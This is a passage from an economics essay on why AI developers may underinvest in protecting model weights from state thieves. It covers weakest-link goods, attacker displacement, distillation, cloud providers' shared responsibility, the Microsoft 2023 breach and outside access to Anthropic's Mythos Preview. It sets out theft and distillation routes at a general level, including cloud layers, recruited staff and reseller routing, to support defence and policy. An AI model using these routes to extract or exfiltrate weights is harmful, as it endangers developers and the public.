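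The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

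An agreement on security would be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow down. Developers who promised to guard their weights to a common standard could still decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk grows if the standard delays new models, or if developers check one another's compliance by exchanging research plans. Developers could avoid exchanging plans by having an independent inspector report only whether each company met the standard.

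Antitrust experts seem to favour clarifying the law over changing it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked several of them about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help developers that want to work together on security but are held back by legal uncertainty. It would not protect them completely, because private plaintiffs can sue even when regulators approve.

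The law also does not stop a developer from improving its own security, publishing its methods or asking Congress to regulate the whole industry. It can explain why developers have not signed a binding agreement, but not why an individual developer has not adopted cheap, useful protections.

Letting competitors agree on how to handle harms to other people is also risky. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's largest carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Carmakers bore little of the harm from smog, so competing to build a cleaner car would have raised expenses for all of them and brought little reward. AI developers who bear only a small part of the loss from theft could have the same reason to agree on a weak standard. This is an argument for making any joint commitment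 a minimum that each company is free to exceed.

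## Whether the least secure developer sets the level for all

The fourth step of the market-failure case is that a careful company's security spending may do little for the public as long as a careless competitor holds a model about as good.

### Weakest links and other public goods

Protection against the misuse of stolen models is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of such a good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other possibilities. The supply of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. The supply of a best-shot good equals the largest contribution, as when several people try for a prize and only one has to succeed.

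In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Varian worked out who free-rides, or leaves the effort to others, in each case. Each participant weighs the benefit of a more reliable system against the cost of its own effort. Suppose three firms, A, B and C, would choose 5, 3 and 1 units of effort if each acted alone.

| Kind of good | What counts | Who makes the effort | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
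| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | A supplies 5, the others nothing | 5 |
| Best shot | The largest effort | A supplies 5, the others nothing | 5 |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | All three supply the same amount | At most 1 |

With a weakest-link good, the firm that gains least from each dollar it spends sets the level for all, because any effort above the lowest firm's is wasted. The three firms could also get stuck at a level below 1, since none of them benefits from doing more than the others.

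AI security includes total-effort, best-shot and weakest-link goods. Warnings about attackers resemble a total-effort good because they add up. A secure hardware design that anyone may copy is a best-shot good because developers need only the best one. Guarding a set of near-equal models is closest to a weakest-link good.

Of the three cases, the weakest link produces the least free riding. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall tends to be smaller than with total effort, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect, and that it is worse with a best-shot good. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments where people played these games.

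In Varian's model, identical participants can reach the level of effort that is best for the group. The fourth step therefore adds to underinvestment only if developers differ, so that the one with the least to lose or the highest costs limits how much the others invest. Varian found that when costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more participants join, so the lowest level of security among developers would fall as more companies reached the frontier.

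His optimum counts only the participants' own benefits, so identical developers that reached it would still underinvest if they ignored losses to outsiders.

### Three developers with near-equal models

Suppose two of three developers each face a 5% yearly risk of model theft, the third faces a 50% risk, and the risks are independent. The chance that nobody loses a model in a given year is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 55%.

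| | Risk at each strong developer | Risk at the weak developer | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 50% | 55% |
| Strong developers improve | 1% | 50% | 51% |
| Weak developer catches up | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| All three improve | 1% | 5% | 7% |

Overall risk would fall by only 4 percentage points if the two strong developers removed four-fifths of their own risk, but by about 40 points if the weak developer matched their current security. Catching up would probably also be less expensive, because the weak developer could copy measures the others already use.

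Once the weak developer has caught up, the same improvement by the strong ones lowers the overall risk by 7 points instead of 4. The weak developer's neglect therefore roughly halves the value of the others' extra work. If security were a pure weakest-link good, that work would have no value until the weak developer improved. The example would be closer to that case if thieves always attacked the easiest target.

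The chance of at least one theft is the right measure only if a second stolen model adds little harm. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since an attacker with one excellent model has limited use for another. It is less true of the developers' own losses, because each robbed company must repair its own systems.

### How one firm's exposure discourages the others

A weak competitor can also make a careful developer less careful. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using the example of airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

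In their example with two airlines, screening costs 185 and prevents an expected loss of 200 from an airline's own bags. Screening is therefore worthwhile if the other airline also screens. If the other doesn't, there is a 10% chance that one of its bags will destroy the first airline's plane anyway, which reduces the value of screening to 180. Either both airlines screen or neither does, even though each has an expected cost of 280 when neither screens and only 185 when both do. This is a coordination game like the one in which two developers each want to match the other's security.

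The reasoning about luggage also applies to AI developers if a thief gains little from a second near-equal model. Suppose a security programme would remove a 20% risk of a theft that would cost the developer $10 billion. The programme is worth $2 billion if competitors' models are safe. If the thief has a 50% chance of getting an equivalent model elsewhere and doing the same damage with it, the programme is worth only $1 billion. The developer would then refuse to pay $1.5 billion for it, though it would pay that much if competitors' models were safe.

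The developer in the earlier worked example would react in the same way, cutting its security spending from $0.35 billion a year to $0.22 billion. The social optimum would also fall, from $1.31 billion to $0.90 billion, because society gains less from protecting one model while an equivalent one is exposed. Some of the careful developer's cutback is therefore sensible, and the remedy is for its competitor to improve its security.

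One firm's decision to invest in security can also lead others to invest. In Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* (2003), a third airline exposes two others to far more danger than they pose to each other. Screening costs each of the two 85, but it is worth only about 71 while nobody else screens. Once the third airline starts screening, the value rises to 90 and the other two start as well. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, added that the smallest group that can get the rest to invest is also the cheapest to persuade. A government with a limited budget might therefore do best to start with the developer whose weak security exposes the others most.

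Tipping raises firms' security spending only to the level that serves their own interests. If the weak competitor's risk fell from 50% to 5%, the developer in the worked example would raise its spending from $0.22 billion to $0.34 billion, but the socially optimal amount would then be $1.28 billion.

### How close the models are

The least secure developer matters only if its model is worth stealing. If the developer with the 50% risk were a year behind, its weights might offer a thief little more than models that were already free to download. Most of the danger would then come from the leader's 5% risk, so better security at the trailing developer would hardly help.

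A lead of a few months falls between these cases, because a thief who stole the laggard's weights would get roughly what the leader had a few months earlier. Even a few months may make a big difference. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. At that rate, a stolen model four months behind the leader's would be at least one doubling behind.

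By Amodei's account, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so their released models in late 2026 are better described as nearly equal. The essay cites both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as evidence of rapid progress in cyberattack abilities. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's set of safety grades. Officials apparently thought that more than one company had a model worth controlling.

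The weakest-link argument fits models that people can compare, but it may fail for the unreleased models most worth stealing. The essay argues that the most capable and dangerous models probably operate inside the companies, with little or no outside scrutiny. If one developer had such a model well ahead of everyone else's, that developer's security would matter most, and outsiders might not know about its lead.

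Some AI companies can also be left out when identifying the weakest link. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so nobody needs to steal them. A Chinese intelligence service would have easier ways than hacking to get a model from a company in China, so for that attacker the weakest link is the least secure frontier developer outside the country.

### What public comparisons measure

It is hard to tell from public sources which developer is the least secure. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies from A to F in six areas. They relied on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

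These grades are poor evidence of how well companies protect their weights from theft. xAI may well have the weakest security of the American developers, but its F does little to establish that. The index has 37 indicators, and judging by their titles, none is specifically about weight security. The closest cover rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, and how companies monitor and control their models internally. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, including one on whether a company took part in the institute's own survey. A developer could therefore lose marks for keeping quiet about its defences to avoid helping attackers, or gain them by describing mediocre defences at length.

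The research organisation FAR.AI relied less on disclosure for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four developers' safeguards against misuse under identical conditions and found that the safeguards varied widely. A similar test of the security of model weights would need the companies' consent, because it would mean trying to break into their networks.

Security reviews that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 address weight theft, but they cover only two companies. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) writes that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) puts both below SL3. The difference hardly matters here because SL3 is not meant to stop state attackers.

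If the reviews are right, even the leading developers are weak against state attackers, so the contrast between strong and weak developers may be misleading. Suppose two developers with equal models each face a 50% risk of theft. The chance of at least one theft is 75%. If one developer cuts its risk to 5%, that chance falls by about 22 points, to about 53%. If the other does the same, it falls by about 43 more, to about 10%. A developer that acts alone therefore reduces the overall risk least when all the others are exposed too, which strengthens the case for a joint commitment or a rule.

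### Rules for laggards and the risk of shutting out competitors

Leading developers could benefit a great deal from a rule that binds the others. In the three-developer example, suppose a strong developer would lose $10 billion if a thief took any of the three models. Cutting its own risk from 5% to 1% would save it an expected $0.19 billion a year, while a rule that brought the weak developer's risk down to 5% would save it about $4.1 billion a year. The difference is smaller if a theft from a competitor would hurt the strong developer less than a theft of its own model. The strong developer could even gain from a competitor's breach if the competitor's customers left as a result.

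Voluntary promises do not bind a developer that makes none. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models in 2025, but that most such efforts remain voluntary. Even the leading developers have weakened their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

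A fixed legal standard suits a weakest-link problem. Varian showed that making one party pay for every failure does not work. The party that receives the payment loses nothing when the system fails, so it stops making an effort, and its neglect brings down the whole system. He found that a negligence rule can work, where a court or regulator sets a required level of care and only those who fall below it pay. With a standard in place, each firm also knows what to expect of the others, which helps them avoid settling at a low level of care.

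Kunreuther and Heal suggested that an industry association could serve the same purpose by letting members refuse business from firms that ignore its security rules. An airline that turns away unscreened bags protects its own planes. AI developers aren't directly connected in this way, so boycotting a lax competitor would damage its business without making anyone's weights harder to steal, unless the threat of a boycott persuaded it to improve. Such an association would therefore be much closer to a cartel in AI than in aviation.

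Government rules can exclude competitors too. If protection against state attackers cost every developer $1 billion a year, it would take 2% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and half the revenue of one earning $2 billion. A leader might support the requirement for that reason alone, especially if it already met the standard. It could still be right about the rule. In the three-developer example, the rule that lowers the risk of theft from 55% to 14% also costs the leaders nothing.

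The design of the rule matters more than the motives behind it. A rule that applied only to models above a certain capability level would exempt a small company with an older or less dangerous model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that frontier developers jointly commit to protecting their riskiest internal models against at least OC4, the class of attacker behind a state's standard operations. The essay puts these companies at roughly SL3, so the leaders would have to spend money too. It also suggests that they share security tools openly or sell them to smaller companies on favourable terms, which would lower the cost of catching up.

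Some companies would still be unable to afford a frontier model and the security it needs. Keeping them out may be justified if a theft from them would endanger everyone else, but customers would have fewer suppliers and probably higher prices. A regulator should count both effects as drawbacks of the rule.

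## Whether better security at one firm sends attackers elsewhere

When one developer improves its security, an attacker may turn to another, which is called displacement. This can reverse the market-failure case. A developer that only diverts the attacker passes its loss on to a competitor and leaves outsiders in the same danger, so it may spend more on security than society would want. If its security discourages or weakens attackers in general, other people benefit without paying, and the developer spends too little.

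### How much displacement would reverse the case

Suppose a share *d* of the thefts a developer prevents happen at a competitor instead and do the same damage there. Preventing a theft saves the developer its private loss *L* and saves society an average of *(1 − d)(L + E)*, where *E* is the external loss. The developer overspends if society's saving is smaller than its own, which happens when *d* is greater than *E/(L + E)*.

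In the earlier worked example, a theft costs the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, so the developer overspends only if more than 90% of the thefts it prevents move elsewhere. The table assumes that a theft from a competitor costs the developer nothing, so the developer spends $0.35 billion a year in every row.

| Share of prevented thefts that move elsewhere | Society's saving per theft prevented | Best yearly spending for society | The developer's $0.35bn is |
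|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100bn | $1.31bn | Too little |
| 50% | $50bn | $0.90bn | Too little |
| 90% | $10bn | $0.35bn | About right |
| 95% | $5bn | $0.22bn | Too much |

If outsiders stood to lose only as much as the developer, displacement above 50% would be enough to reverse the case.

A displaced theft may also do less damage than the original. *“Eggshell” Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that shifting crime can benefit society, because the people a crime would hurt most tend to take the most precautions. By the same reasoning, a developer with an unusually dangerous model would do some good by pushing a thief towards a weaker one.

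### Visible bars and hidden safes

Economists worked out the theory for ordinary theft. In *Private security and the public safety* (1978), Clotfelter discussed how one victim's reasons for preventing crime can differ from those of victims as a group. According to *Alarming Behavior*, Collett-Schmitt's dissertation on burglar alarms, Clotfelter argued that too many households buy protection when it diverts criminals to their neighbours.

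Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, developed a more detailed model in which a precaution can reduce how much a thief takes after getting in, divert the thief to another house, or deter theft in general by making it less rewarding. A household acting alone ignores general deterrence, because its own precautions hardly change how much thieves steal across a city.

Iron bars on a window divert thieves to other houses because the bars are visible from the street. A safe that a thief discovers only after breaking in doesn't divert anyone, but if many houses have safes, they deter burglary everywhere by making it less profitable. Shavell proved that households acting alone buy fewer hidden precautions than they would choose as a group. They may buy too many visible ones if diversion is the stronger effect, or too few if deterrence is.

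If thieves could compare houses perfectly, each household would want slightly better protection than its neighbours. In Shavell's model, this contest can settle only at a level of protection so high that nobody steals, and it may not settle at all. AI developers in such a contest would compete to raise security rather than cut it to move faster. This would happen only if attackers could see which developer was weakest and then left the others alone.

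Shavell did not count stolen goods as a loss to society, since the thief gains what the victim loses. By that standard, even victims acting as a group would spend too much on protection. The standard suits stolen jewellery better than model weights, because most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people other than the thief and the owner.

### Car trackers and bank guards

Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car, provided a good test of hidden protection because nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so thieves cannot choose to avoid them. When an owner reports a theft, the police switch on the transmitter and follow its signal. They recovered 95% of stolen cars that had one, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall.

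In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) studied the spread of the Lojack car tracker across American cities. Their data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, and included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population. Installing a tracker does not make thieves less likely to target that car, so Ayres and Levitt could treat any fall in thefts as a benefit to car owners in general.

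Ayres and Levitt found that every three Lojack trackers installed in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Other crimes did not change appreciably, so car thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary or robbery. Buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional tracker was as much as 15 times its social cost, so the market supplied far too few. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after Lojack arrived. These drops are weaker evidence than the comparison across cities, because crime was changing quickly for other reasons.

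Only about 2% of cars had a tracker five years after Lojack entered a city. A University of Notre Dame lecture, *Lojack*, explains how so few trackers could matter. If 3% of cars have trackers, a thief who steals 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of stealing at least one with a tracker (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The signal can then lead police to the workshop that breaks up stolen cars for parts. Police closed 53 such workshops in Los Angeles this way.

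In Mexico, Ford fitted the same device to certain models in four states and advertised which ones had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 to compare thefts before and after. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, which prevented about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by about 22 a year, so roughly 18% of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere. Because of the advertising, the device harmed some other owners instead of protecting everyone, although total thefts still fell.

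Displacement is hard to measure. An earlier draft of the Mexican study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), had concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. Collett-Schmitt found that burglary fell only slightly in American counties with more alarms. This could mean that alarms turn many burglars away but send nearly as many to other targets, or that they do little of either.

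*The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) examines ten years of Italian bank robberies. Hiring a guard made a robbery 35–40% less likely, but more than half of that reduction was offset by robberies displaced to nearby unguarded banks. The later abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When defense is not a public good* (2020) suggests restricting guards in sparse rural markets and requiring them in dense urban ones.

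The 18% in the final Mexican study is far below the 90% needed to reverse the conclusion of the worked example. But the burglar-alarm results cannot rule out a share that high, and the Italian figure would reverse the case if outsiders lost no more from a theft than the developer did.

### What an attacker can see at an AI developer

Attackers can see a published security certificate, like bars on a window, but undisclosed monitoring and decoy files are hidden from them, like a tracker. Certificates would help developers trust one another's security, but attackers could also use them to choose which company to try next.

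Hidden monitoring can protect other companies because intelligence services reuse their tools. If one developer catches a spy using an unknown software flaw and reports it, the software's maker can fix it for everyone. The attacker loses a tool that would have worked elsewhere, much as car thieves lost their workshops. The developer receives only part of this benefit, so it has too little reason to look for such tools or share what it finds. The comparison with car theft is imperfect because a car thief risks prison, while a hacker working for a foreign government from within that country usually does not.

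### Attackers who look for the cheapest way in

An attacker can also change methods and keep the same target. Böhme and Moore (2010) write in *The Iterated Weakest Link* that when British banks began checking PINs instead of signatures, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose sharply. The banks had not foreseen how quickly criminals would adapt.

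In one model, a defender protects an asset worth $1 million against 25 kinds of attack, each of which would cost the defender $25,000. The defender expects the easiest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000 and so on, but these estimates may be wrong. The attacker knows the true costs and in each round uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack before the next round. If the defender's estimates are exact, it blocks the 11 cheapest attacks and none of the rest is profitable.

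| Defender's uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought if it has only one chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender that is unsure of its weak points, but can add defences later, benefits from buying fewer at first and letting attacks reveal where it needs more. With moderate uncertainty, waiting raises the defender's return on security spending from 31% to 53%, even though more attacks succeed. Böhme and Moore conclude that market failure is a "sufficient but not necessary" cause of underinvestment. This is a problem for the sixth step of the market-failure case, because a developer's weak security might reflect sensible waiting.

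However, waiting works in the model because each attack is visible and costs only 2.5% of the asset's value. A developer may never notice that its weights were stolen, and it cannot undo the theft. It is closer to the model's defender with only one chance, who gives up when very uncertain. Böhme and Moore also leave out harm to others, which they accept might justify government action even when waiting is best for the defender.

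When attackers can switch methods, any partial defence is worth less to both the developer and society, but this switching does not by itself shift the loss to another company. If a developer secures its servers but neglects staff vetting, a spy may just recruit an employee instead. Because there are so many ways to steal a model's weights, much of the benefit of protection against state attackers may come only when the developer has blocked the last easy one.

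### Whether a state would move to another developer

Car thieves and bank robbers have limited time, so an attempt on one target usually replaces an attempt on another. A leading intelligence service can mount more than 100 standard operations a year, by RAND's estimate, so it can attack all of the few frontier developers at once. A developer that repels such an attack therefore diverts few attacks to its competitors, which were already being attacked. Repelling the attack may still achieve little if the least secure competitor has an equally good model, but this weakest-link problem arises even if no attacker switches targets.

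The most capable operations are harder to repeat, because even a rich state has a limited supply of elite hackers, unknown software flaws and well-placed agents. It also has a reason to attack companies one at a time, since using a secret flaw against several at once increases the chance that one of them will discover it. If one developer became nearly impossible to penetrate, the state's intelligence service might reassign its best team to a competitor. But a well-defended company that keeps that team busy for years protects its competitors during that time.

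SL5 protection, which is meant to stop these operations, is therefore the most likely to send attackers from one developer to another. There is no confirmed state theft of a frontier model to study, so nobody can say how large this effect would be.

### Distillation as another way to gain abilities

A state may also gain a model's abilities without stealing its weights, if its companies distil the model. A September 2026 joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names six Chinese companies that did this to American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They had extracted billions of tokens of text through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was likely aware of it, which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

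DeepSeek and Moonshot each drew on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They seem to have wanted the best abilities of every developer's models, so better defences at one developer would not necessarily have led them to take more from the others. But distillation is much cheaper than a top-level spying operation and easier to carry out against every developer at once.

The advisory provides clearer evidence that attackers switch between methods. The companies sent requests through the developers' own services, cloud providers, resellers that hide customer details, and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". When a developer blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. The agencies therefore recommend that developers, cloud providers and resellers compare their records.

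They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A customer whose account is blocked knows to try another route, but one who gets slightly worse answers does not. The hidden car tracker has the same advantage. However, some companies already test the answers they receive for such countermeasures.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful, though the overall pattern it describes is more credible. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

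Distillation makes it less valuable to secure weights alone. Suppose distilling a model would already let a state do 60% of the damage it could do with the weights. In the worked example, preventing a theft would then save society $40 billion instead of $100 billion, and the best yearly spending on weight security would fall from $1.31 billion to $0.79 billion. If the developer's own loss shrank in proportion, its spending would fall to $0.18 billion, so it would still underinvest.

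The 60% is invented, and there are reasons to think distillation gives a state much less than the weights would. The distiller still has to train a model, and the result may not match the original. Developers can also train their models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, which keeps those answers out of the distiller's training data, while a thief with the weights can remove the refusals. The abilities that the advisory says DeepSeek extracted include legal work, writing and agentic functions, with no mention of weapons. But other companies extracted software engineering skills, which overlap with those needed for hacking.

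Developers can lose more through distillation when their other defences fail. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers move reasoning traces, the records of a model's working, between models. This could have made it cheaper to distil a rival model. Better protection against distillation would make weight theft more attractive, so a developer that improved only one defence could attract more attacks on the other.

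A competitor also cannot use a paid service to distill a model that the developer has not released. A state that wants such a model must steal the weights or break into the developer's internal systems to use it. Weight security is therefore most valuable before release. After release, distillation can begin at once. According to the advisory, for example, Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

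## How developers and cloud providers divide responsibility

Most frontier developers keep their model weights in data centres owned by other companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. These developers therefore rely on a supplier for part of their security, and the supplier may lose much less than the developer if someone steals the weights.

### Who controls each layer around a stored model

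Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers under the "shared-responsibility model". The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the base software that runs the machines, while the customer secures its own code, data and accounts.

To deploy a finished model, the developer encrypts the file containing its weights and places it in the cloud provider's storage. A separate key service, which the provider runs, gives the decryption key only to accounts the developer has approved. Before a server starts answering questions, it fetches the file, obtains the key and loads the decrypted weights into the memory of its AI chips. On ordinary hardware, the weights stay there in readable form for as long as the server runs.

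| Layer | Who usually controls it | How a thief could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and guards | Provider | Walk up to the server |
| Chips and servers | Provider and its suppliers | Plant a component that reads memory |
| Base software | Provider | Copy memory from an administrator's account |
| Key service | Provider runs it, developer sets the permissions | Pose as an approved account |
| Code that runs the model | Developer | Exploit an unpatched flaw |
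| Staff accounts | Developer | Trick or recruit an engineer |

The division of responsibility changes when a developer sells its model through the cloud provider's own service. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for other companies' models, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its staff run and the developer cannot access.

Popular models also exist in many copies. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, inferred that the weights of Anthropic's Claude models sit in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, based on the regions where customers can buy the models. Developers have also created exposed copies themselves. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on SL5 protection, said in the talk *Security* that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops.

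A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a developer that stores them with several cloud providers faces the same weakest-link problem that exists between developers. If three providers each carry a 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance of losing the weights somewhere is about 6% a year. Adding a fourth provider with a 10% risk raises it to about 15%. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, acknowledges this danger. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it warns that new computing capacity is arriving from providers of "uneven security maturity".

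### Why both parties do too little

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analysed groups whose members share a joint result but cannot see one another's effort. A member who keeps half of the result will not do a dollar's worth of extra work unless it earns the team at least two dollars. Shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so no way of dividing the result gives every member the full reward for extra effort.

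The same reasoning applies to a developer and its provider, although they share a loss instead of a gain. Neither can easily monitor the other. Habryka doubts that Anthropic has access to the providers' cameras or to reliable records of who approaches the machines. The providers cannot see how carefully Anthropic vets its researchers. After a theft, the developer and provider might never agree on whose neglect allowed it.

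As an example with invented figures, suppose a thief can get in through the developer's layers or the provider's. Each route carries a 10% yearly risk of theft, and spending *z* billion dollars on a route cuts its risk to *0.1/(1 + 10z)*. As before, a theft costs the developer $10 billion and outsiders $90 billion. The table adds the two risks together.

| Arrangement | Developer's yearly spending | Provider's yearly spending | Yearly risk of theft |
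|---|---|---|---|
| Provider pays at most $100 million after a theft | $0.21bn | $0 | 13.2% |
| Contract splits the developer's loss equally | $0.12bn | $0.12bn | 8.9% |
| One company owns every layer | $0.22bn | $0.22bn | 6.3% |
| Best for society | $0.90bn | $0.90bn | 2.0% |

With its liability capped, the provider would save only ten cents from its first dollar of security spending, so it spends nothing. The developer bears the other $9.9 billion of its own loss but cannot decide how the provider secures its buildings. Splitting the loss equally makes the provider more careful but the developer less careful. Neither company bears the outsiders' $90 billion loss under any of these contracts.

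Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider who can collect penalties. If the government fined the provider $10 billion after a theft and kept the money, both companies would face the full $10 billion and the risk would fall to 6.3%. If the developer received the money instead, it would have no reason to take care, as in Varian's model.

Amazon's standard customer agreement caps its liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous twelve months, and excludes lost profits. A frontier developer may pay billions of dollars a year for computing, so the cap could be fairly high. The exclusion matters more, because most of a developer's loss from a theft would be future profits. But the largest developers negotiate their own contracts and rarely disclose the security terms.

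Some providers have another reason to take care because they own part of the developer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. In the example, a provider with no contractual liability but a 27% stake would bear $2.7 billion of the loss. It would spend $0.06 billion on security, lowering the total risk from 13.2% to 9.2%. Unlike a contract that splits the loss, the stake doesn't weaken the developer's own incentive to take care. But Google and Microsoft also build competing models, so they could benefit somewhat from a rival's loss.

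A cloud provider that lets one customer's secrets be stolen may lose other customers too. If that threat were strong enough, the provider would have reason to protect those secrets almost regardless of the terms of its contract.

### Microsoft's 2023 breach

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to certify that someone has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the hackers forge logins for government and business accounts too. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A similar failure at a company that hosts model weights could let a thief pose as an engineer who has permission to read them.

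The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated the breach. Its 2024 report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that the company's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft should have retired the key used in the breach in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them after the procedure contributed to a major outage. Other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked.

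The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed access records included in a more expensive licence it had paid for. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, which it corrected only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

Externalities explain only part of this. Retiring an old key costs very little compared with a scandal of this size, so Microsoft's failure to do it looks like a mistake even for the company itself. But any provider would be tempted to put reliability first, because an outage brings complaints within minutes, while an unretired key causes no trouble until a thief uses it. Charging extra for access records is clearer evidence of poor incentives, because Microsoft was earning money from the information customers needed to detect its failures.

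Microsoft then gave more customers the detailed records at no extra charge and started a company-wide security programme in November 2023. After the board's report, it tied part of senior executives' pay to security. It also moved signing keys into specialised hardware that replaces them automatically, and said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the programme. The scale of this effort suggests that Microsoft could have done much of it earlier, and that fear of losing customers had not been enough to make it do so.

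The board's comparison is also evidence against judging all cloud companies by Microsoft's example, since its competitors faced similar incentives and had better protections. The board's public inquiry pressed Microsoft to reform, but there may be no such inquiry next time, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

### Outsiders' access to Mythos Preview

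Developers also rely on contractors for work such as writing and grading training examples. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) added that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. It had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

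Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment.

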